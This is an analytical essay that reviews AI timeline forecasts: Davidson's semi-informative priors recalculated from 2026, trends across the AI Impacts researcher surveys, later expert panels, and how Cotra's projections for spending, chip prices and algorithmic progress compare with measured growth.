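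The start date matters less than one might expect. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing as a brain does, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age is treated as just as likely to produce AGI as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability was about 3%.

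### Where "1 in 300" comes from

The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 depends mostly on the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance is 8.9%, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1.5%. Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

Davidson used four comparisons to estimate the annual chance of developing AGI. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate was 1 in 50, and his cautious one, which allowed for the failed projects missing from the list, was 1 in 300. The second comparison was with technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming that history contains two of these, he put AGI's chance below 1 in 130 a year. The third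 was with other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability above 1 in 100, an implausible number of them should succeed within a decade. The fourth used a finding by the research group AI Impacts that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. This comparison had the best data, but Davidson thought proving a theorem was too unlike building AGI for it to be very informative.

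He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

A year in which ten people work on AI should count less than one in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research done to date. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take, and because research usually gets harder as a field matures.

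To set the odds, he assumed that the 1-in-300 figure applied to a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, a year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 typical years and the 16 years to come as about 40, so the formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

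His third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, and he averaged four versions of it. The easiest to redo borrows from Cotra. It starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while its makers look for bugs, and assumes even odds of success by the time a run uses 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by evolution. That range spans 20 tenfold increases, and GPT-3, trained in 2020 with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, had covered about 2.5 of them. If the largest run grows by another 6.3 tenfold increases by 2036, the chance of AGI is 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3), or 22%. If it grows by 3.3, the chance is 13%.

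Another version spreads an 80% probability evenly over the same 20 steps. A third starts from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956 and assumes a 50% chance of success by 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain performs in 30 years. The last converts the researcher estimate into computation, treating a doubling of all past research as equivalent to five doublings of the computation used in the largest run. The average of the four, across low and high spending, was 15%.

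| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson combined them by giving 30% of the weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. The result was 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. His low estimate of 1% starts at 1 in 1,000, leaves out computation, and puts a 20% chance on AGI being impossible. His high estimate of 18% starts at 1 in 100, counts most failures only from 2000 or later, and assumes a $100 billion training run by 2036.

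Karnofsky used Davidson's figures to judge how surprising Cotra's should seem, which works best if the two sets are independent. They are only partly independent, because Davidson's compute version, which gives the highest probabilities, takes its price and spending forecasts and its estimate for evolution from Cotra's draft. Davidson conceded that bringing in the brain departed from the spirit of his exercise. The first two rows, which give 4% and 8%, provide a check that does not depend on Cotra's work.

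### The same calculation from the end of 2026

Nobody has built AGI as Davidson defined it, so by the end of 2026 there have been 70 years without success, with ten left until 2036. Based only on the number of years, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

The drop from 4.2% comes mostly from having less time left, and very little of it from learning that AGI is hard. Six years have moved from the future to the past, so the denominator is still 379 and the probability has shrunk in proportion to the time left. The chance for any single year has only gone from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance over the next 16 years would still be 4.2%, and the chance by 2100 has hardly changed, from 18% to 17%. If the calculation counts research instead of years, and research still grows by 11% a year, the chance by 2036 falls from 8% to 5%.

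The compute version is more complicated, because computation has not grown at the rate of one trial a year. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He tried $100 million and $100 billion for the cost of the largest run in 2036, and used $1 billion in his final estimate. Measured from GPT-3, which cost $4.6 million, the computation used in the largest run would grow each year by a factor of 1.6 if the 2036 run cost $100 million, 1.9 if it cost $1 billion, and 2.5 if it cost $100 billion. He knew the lowest figure was cautious, since spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018.

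If spending had kept growing tenfold every two years after 2020 while prices fell as he assumed, the largest run would have grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, reaching roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and $4.6 billion by the end of 2026. That is about 130 times as much computation as on his $1 billion path.

If Davidson had known this in 2020, his compute estimate would have been higher. His four versions give an average of about 20% for a path to a $100 billion run, compared with about 14% for a $1 billion run. But viewed from the end of 2026, most of that growth has already happened, and a bigger run that didn't produce AGI counts as another failure in this framework, so the estimate now depends on how much growth is still to come. The table starts from the $4.6 billion run and assumes prices keep falling at Davidson's rate. The last column combines all three kinds of trial using his final weights,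 updated for the failures up to 2026.

| Largest run in 2036 | Growth per year | Compute version | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still $4.6 billion | 1.3 times | 4% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 1.8 times | 8% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 2.3 times | 12% | 5% |
| Growth continues as before | 4.2 times | 19% | 7% |

The compute version rises above Davidson's original 15% only if the largest training run grows at least threefold every year for another decade. Higher spending alone could not sustain that growth. At the rate of price decline Davidson assumed, threefold growth would mean a run costing around $15 trillion in 2036, and the growth in the last row of the table would mean one costing several times the output of the world economy. Cotra's spending limit of 1% of American GDP would be about $340 billion. So unless chips improve much faster than Davidson expected, rapid growth since 2020 isn't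 enough to bring the estimate back to 15%. The combined prior for 2036 is now about 4%, half its original value.

Davidson ran a similar update. Many readers in 2021 were sure that AGI was at least five years away, and when he ruled it out until 2025, his central estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

### How much should anyone trust these numbers?

The most obvious weakness is that Davidson chose the reference classes by intuition. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) treats them as the most important part of the framework, along with the upward adjustments from counting research and computation. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from first idea to working machine, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson didn't know what probabilities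 these would give. He also proposed, but had not carried out, a test that would list the technologies people in 1920 expected to matter and check how well his method would have predicted them. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that the method's probabilities match how often such technologies are developed.

The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers search for them. His complaint applies to the compute version, where a reader who wants to change the first-trial probability has to trace a guess about calendar years through a growth rate for American research and then an exchange rate between researchers and chips.

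Other critics doubt that each trial either produces AGI or doesn't. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of the explainer, thought that AGI might come in degrees, that the "first trial" was not a clear-cut event, and that assigning a probability to it was useless. Davidson has a good answer to the point about the first trial. His 1 in 300 equals a 25% chance of success within a century of serious effort. People can debate that figure without believing in trials, and dividing the century into months instead of years doesn't change the result.

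Davidson also tested what happens if AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first century still set at 25%, the probability for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because early success becomes nearly impossible, so the same 25% falls mostly in later decades. One academic reviewer still thought he had paid too little attention to sequences of breakthroughs, since each one would change the odds of the next. Davidson had simulated sequences too, and their results were within a factor of two of his simple model's once AI research had gone on for about 50 years.

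That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps are left. Under Laplace's rule, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 if one achievement is missing, but less than 1% if three are missing, each independent of the others and researched since 1956. Davidson left the number of missing steps out of his estimate because it requires a judgement about the state of AI. The independence assumption is also extreme, because it implies that solving 997 of a thousand problems wouldn't make the last three any more likely to be solved.

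None of this accounts for the possibility that AGI comes in degrees. Under Davidson's definition, software that could do nine-tenths of cognitive work as cheaply as people would not be AGI, so every year up to and including its arrival would count as a failure. Such software might well be enough for TAI, which is what Karnofsky was forecasting, so past failures to build AGI are weaker evidence about TAI than about AGI.

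The same academic reviewer objected to using a single probability, because 8% from a well-understood process may call for different decisions than 8% from many guesses. Davidson agreed that merging the versions suits someone who wants the best average outcome. In his example, one plausible model out of five implies that AGI is near, and preparing for it would be hugely beneficial if that model is right. Someone who follows the average may decide not to prepare, while someone who wants to avoid the worst regret will. For a funder like Open Philanthropy, the 18% at the top of his range may therefore matter as much as the 8% in the middle.

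The prior's largest omission, a deliberate one, is what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were plainly far from AGI. By the end of 2026 it makes them too low. The calculation would give the same 2.6% if AI had made no progress since GPT-3, and the version based on computation counts each more capable model as another failure to build AGI.

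Davidson wrote that a prior like his isn't useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, nobody needs one to predict the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. AI capabilities are much harder to interpret than an announcement, but the prior can still be used to work out how strong the evidence from them must be to support a given forecast. Going from 4% to even odds of AGI by 2036 requires evidence about 24 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't.

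## What did AI researchers expect, and how have their answers moved?

The researchers who build AI systems are best placed to judge the abilities that Davidson's prior leaves out, and Karnofsky took their views from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, Grace and her colleagues invited 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey. They offered a reward for the survey, which took about 12 minutes, and 352 people (21%) responded.

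Each respondent who got the main question gave three estimates of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, would exist. Some gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and others gave the probability of HLMI within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. The average reaches 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

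An average like this can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would exist by 2061 and the other half were sure it wouldn't, the average probability for that year would still be 50%. The actual answers varied widely. The combined date was 30 years away for researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict the answers, so there was no sign of experienced researchers converging on a date.

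### All tasks or all occupations?

Some respondents were instead asked about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 122 years, or by about 2138.

This makes little sense next to the answers about tasks. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the same gap in a later round in *AI Impacts Survey*, and suspected that researchers were choosing not to think too hard about the question.

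In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues offer some possible reasons but say they don't know the answer. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date, perhaps because they are thinking more carefully or because they are fixated on an extreme case.

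The survey supports Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 under either wording, but it supports his forecast for 2060 only if we ignore the answers about occupations. For 2036, the occupations question gives 10% and the tasks question about 20%, and both fit his "more than 10%". For 2060, the tasks question gives 50%, while a straight line between the two published points on the occupations curve gives about 19%. Weighting the two questions equally gives about 35%.

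One of the four jobs, AI researcher, is also closer than HLMI to the automated research that Karnofsky was forecasting. In 2016, respondents from Europe gave even odds that this job would be automated within 80 years, those from Asia within 109 years and those from North America within 124 years. All three are longer than the 45 years for "every task", which includes AI research.

A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 round, people who named a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the effect in the raw data. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when HLMI would become as likely as not, but 30% when they were asked how likely it was within 20 years.

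Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations into one curve, which moved the 2023 median from 2047 to 2073. Part of the change comes from taking the median respondent for each year instead of the average. On that curve, automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The curve hides wide disagreement, since a quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Adamczewski also found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, did this itself in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), though it admitted that leaving out the occupations question biased the result.

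### The later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost identical questions, which makes it possible to follow both dates over time.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

(The later paper gives 2136 for the 2016 occupations date, slightly earlier than the 122 years in the original.)

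Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so researchers as a group had not clearly changed their minds. In the 14 months before the 2023 survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey went to authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

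The direction of that shift is more believable than any of the dates. The answers to both questions moved the same way, and the wording was the same in both years, so whatever distorts the dates should mostly cancel out when the two years are compared. But one of the dates moved by 48 years in 14 months, so it can't have had much evidence behind it.

Two other surveys add less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers that reworded many of the questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the other rounds. AI Impacts has also published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, whose title suggests that expected dates kept moving earlier.

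The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about a form of AGI that excludes physical work. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

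Multiplying by the 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's overall median falls somewhere in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. This is a rough estimate, because it combines medians from separate answers. It is later than 2047, the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that could do every task, including physical ones. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, and its members were predicting when they would agree that AGI had arrived, which might be some time after it did. Still, newer surveys don't always give earlier dates.

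The same panel answered a question closer to transformative AI, which used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10. The Industrial Revolution arguably belongs at level 9, which would put the chance of TAI by 2040 at around 35%. Karnofsky's forecast implies about 17% by 2040 if the probability rises steadily between 2036 and 2060. The experts' estimate of AI's impact had also risen slightly since the summer of 2025.

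The experts therefore thought AI was more likely to have changed the world by 2040 than to have matched professionals at nearly all desk work. These answers are consistent if AI can transform the economy without being fully general, as Karnofsky believed. The difference could also be another effect of how the questions were worded.

Other recent work covers researchers' views on automating AI research rather than their forecast dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes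 a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 round, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future, and 39% said faster progress would.

### How did the 2016 forecasts turn out?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2061, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, many of which respondents expected by now. The table gives the year by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The outcomes involve some judgement, because the milestone definitions don't always match what anybody tested.

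| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: people still won that year's competition |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
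| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, with DeepMind's Agent57 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades in high school | 2026 | 2023 at the latest, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, when Axiom Math's system solved all 12 problems, some after the time limit |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing what to prove | 2059 | Largely met in 2026 |

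Researchers mostly expected software milestones too late and robotics milestones too early. Their forecasts were three to five years too late for coding, essays and Atari, and 25 years too late for the Putnam milestone, which AI reached in less than a third of the time they had expected. AI has not quite met the milestone in the last row. OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026, but people had given the model the problems, and the milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems as well. Even so, the forecast of 2059 now looks about three decades too late.

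These forecasts were medians, so even a perfectly calibrated group would see about half its milestones arrive early. The eight milestones in the table are also a selection. The errors in mathematics stand out because milestones there arrived decades early, whereas Angry Birds and laundry were late by years.

For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the original group had. Part of this shift is an artefact of the survey's design, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the 2016 group was too optimistic. Respondents estimated how many years away a task was, so they couldn't give a date in the past, and AI Impacts kept asking about every task whether or not AI could already do it. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2020, the date from the 2023 round had to be later even if AI had done it on time.

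Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were still too long after they had seen ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in the 2023 round, they expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in 27. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it did either. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI and appeared in November 2026, three years after the survey.

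The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated progress, at least on software. In its spring 2026 survey, experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and a new model came close to their median forecast before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated it.

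Which milestones came early matters for Karnofsky's forecast. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it could arrive late if robots remain clumsy, even after AI has mastered mathematics and programming. TAI that automates research depends much more on the skills that AI gained sooner than researchers expected. Those early gains are therefore a reason to expect this kind of TAI before the survey's date for HLMI, but a weaker reason to expect HLMI itself sooner.

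### Can the survey be trusted?

Critics often start with the response rate, since at most 21% of the people invited to each round took part. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation was also vague about the topic, so people with strong views on it had less reason to opt in.

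A low response rate biases the dates only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. In 2016 the nonrespondents had been in the field longer than the respondents (an average of 11.1 years, compared with 8.6) and had more citations. But neither seniority nor citations predicted the date people gave for HLMI, so including more senior people would probably have changed little. In 2023 people who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Nothing known about the nonrespondents suggests an error nearly as large as the one from changing "tasks" to "occupations".

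AI Impacts has no comparable answer on wording, and it accepts that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". It asks the question in several ways and reports all the results, which reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. The Forecasting Research Institute has had a similar problem. In 2025 it asked its panel what percentage of members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and it reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because if everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would see no chance of most of the panel choosing it. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel.

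Karnofsky complained that researchers hadn't thought very hard about the question. In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought about it extensively. Grace and colleagues cite this low figure as reassurance that people with a cause hadn't taken over the survey. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of bias, but it also supports Karnofsky's complaint, because it means most answers came from people with no special knowledge of the question.

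Spending more time on forecasts might not improve them much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote long explanations. The 2016 survey took 12 minutes. The panel still underestimated near-term progress, and its date for AGI is not far from the date for HLMI that researchers gave ten years earlier.

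On mathematics, the whole group surveyed was wrong by decades in the same direction, and a larger sample in 2023 repeated the mistake. This weakens the best remaining argument for the survey, which is that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate if the individual errors are independent and cancel out. Karnofsky was right to give the survey little weight, although the errors he had reason to worry about in 2021 were in the wording, and the largest ones so far have been about which tasks would be difficult for AI.

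## How fast did spending, chips and algorithms improve compared with the forecast?

Cotra's biological anchors report, the source that Karnofsky relied on most, projects spending on the largest training run, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress. Her forecast for the size of the largest run in 2025 was almost exactly right. Her forecast for algorithmic progress was far too slow, and it delayed her dates more than either of the other two projections.

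### The largest training run

Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, at a price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for the Grok 4 model that xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure was about 20% lower than that, and more than a thousand times the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

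Cotra was partly lucky, because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, and the two errors cancelled out. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to put the cost of the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, not the $1 billion she forecast. If Grok 4 cost $500 million, xAI got 10¹⁸ FLOP for each dollar, 2.5 times as much as she had expected.

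Cotra revised both numbers in 2022. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasons for raising her 2025 estimate of computation per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nvidia's newer chip was two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, big companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. If she had kept the $1 billion figure, her new estimate would have implied a run more than seven times the size of Grok 4's.

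It is harder to tell whether her forecast is still on track. Her growth rates imply a largest run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. In December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included some models that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

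The word "most" allows that Anthropic's biggest models used more, as the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply. Earlier, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he had guessed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one of them, Mythos 5. After McCandlish's statement, he tentatively guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the related Fable 5.0, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the next, bigger run, which Anthropic has delayed to January 2027. Cotra's rates give 1.4 × 10²⁷ for 2027. Because these are one outsider's guesses about one company, the match only weakly suggests that her later, slower growth rates might be close for single runs.

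Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. A $500 million training run would take little more than 1% of it. Companies now use most of their compute for experiments, serving customers and training other models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes an early case, in which OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 while its annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Cotra had based her spending forecast on what a company would pay for a whole project and the share that would go to the final run. She seems to have been right about companies' willingness to spend but to have overestimated the final run's share.

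### The tournament forecasters

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected much less. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their median forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two months after that date, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok-3 therefore used at least four times as much compute as the superforecasters' medians implied, and Grok 4 used 20 times as much as they implied.

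Their long-run forecast did worse. It had spending on the largest training run doubling every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050. Developers seem to have reached that level about 25 years early. Hadshar found that the $35 million forecast was already wrong by 2023, even though it was more recent than Cotra's and was for an earlier date.

The forecasts differed because many of the forecasters estimated what the largest run cost at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra asked what a company would pay for a run it expected to produce a transformative model. Her estimate for 2025 was too high by a factor of perhaps two, and theirs for 2024 proved too low by a much larger factor once the next generation of models came out. The tournament's experts, who mostly worked on existential risks other than AI, were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra than the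 superforecasters were.

The superforecasters did better on algorithms. They expected the computation needed to match AlexNet to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, whereas Cotra had assumed two to three years or slightly more, depending on the anchor. But Cotra was forecasting the computation needed for a transformative model rather than for a single image benchmark.

### Growth rates before and after 2025

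Cotra expected spending to rise fast until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. The table gives both growth rates as yearly multiples, next to the latest figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and Epoch's standard estimate for algorithms. The spending rate up to 2025 is measured from the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost.

| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 3× | 1.4× | 3.5× |
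| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Training compute | 4× | 1.9× | 5× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× to 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.4× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 5× to 6× | 2.4× to 2.6× | 15× |

The measured rates are averages over several models and have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is a factor of four to six a year. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 alone was a factor of about 4.3 a year, almost the same as Cotra's forecast. The record for spending has also risen more slowly than the trend recently. Poleg reports a tenfold increase since GPT-4, which is a factor of about two a year over the three years and four months to July 2026.

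Chips improved a little faster than Cotra expected. Since 2023 the computation that a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years in her forecast and 4.1 years in the superforecasters'. The improvement was uneven, with computation per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cotra had trusted her chip forecast least, but it was one of her better ones for these years.

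Developers also trained models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, a trend it thinks may end around 2027. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra left out run length. This is mostly a difference in accounting, because at Cotra's rental prices a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, so her spending figure already includes it. Epoch AI's own numbers confirm this, because 3.5 times more spending and 1.49 times more computation per dollar multiply to 5.2, which accounts for all the growth without adding run length separately.

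### Where the competing growth rates come from

For the years before 2025, Cotra's inputs imply combined growth of five or six times a year, compared with the 11 or 12 times a year observed. Nearly all of that gap comes from algorithms. People who say her growth rates were too slow usually overstate the gap, because they compare the 11 or 12 with about 2.5 times a year, the product of her rates for the years after 2025.

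The measured figure also depends on how recent the data is. Astral Codex Ten uses 10.7, which comes from multiplying growth in computation of 3.6 times a year by growth in algorithms of three times. A 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model uses 12, because it puts growth in computation at four to five times. Epoch AI's latest figure of five for computation gives 15. All three results use the same estimate for algorithms, so they are not independent.

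The baselines differ too. The update gives 2.5 as the starting growth rate in Davidson's model, which happens to be close to the product of Cotra's later rates. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6. He may have copied this by mistake from his figure for the measured growth in physical computation, which is also 3.6, but Cotra's inputs can also produce it. Her forecast has training compute growing about 2.8 times a year on average from 2020 to 2030, and multiplying that by algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year gives 3.6.

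### Which error moved the date?

The calculation below uses the medium-horizon anchor, which largely determines Cotra's median, to show how much each input matters. It starts with her $1 billion run in 2025, puts no ceiling on algorithmic gains, and keeps her spending limit of 1% of American GDP. Her own rates give a date slightly earlier than 2044 because the calculation counts algorithmic gains from 2020. Counting them from 2025 would give 2044. Each of the middle rows replaces one of her rates with the measured rate.

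| Inputs | Medium-horizon run affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2041 |
| Spending grows 3.5 times a year | 2041 |
| Computation per dollar grows 1.49 times a year | 2040 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 2032 |
| All three | 2029 |

Faster spending barely changes the date. On Cotra's own path, the largest run is already close to the spending limit by 2041, and developers who reach the limit sooner still have to wait for chips and algorithms to improve. Algorithmic progress has no such limit in this version, so its faster rate brings the date forward by nine years. Changing all three inputs brings it forward another three years, but only if somebody pays about $280 billion for a single run in 2029, more than 500 times what Grok 4 probably cost.

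The 2032 date requires algorithms to be nearly 800,000 times as efficient by then as they were in 2020. Cotra, however, capped the total gains. Under a cap of 100 times, which progress at the measured rate of three times a year would have reached by early 2024, the date goes back to 2051 however fast algorithms improve before that. Anyone who uses faster algorithmic progress to shorten Cotra's timeline therefore also has to believe that her caps were too low. The measured rate gives a gain of about 240 times by 2025, which is some evidence that a cap of 100 is too low, if those gains would carry over to a transformative model.

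### Why Cotra's estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study because she thought benchmarks were easier to improve on. If she had kept the 16 months, or a gain of 1.7 times a year, the medium-horizon run would become affordable in 2038. So about three of the nine years come from her adjustment and six from the study.

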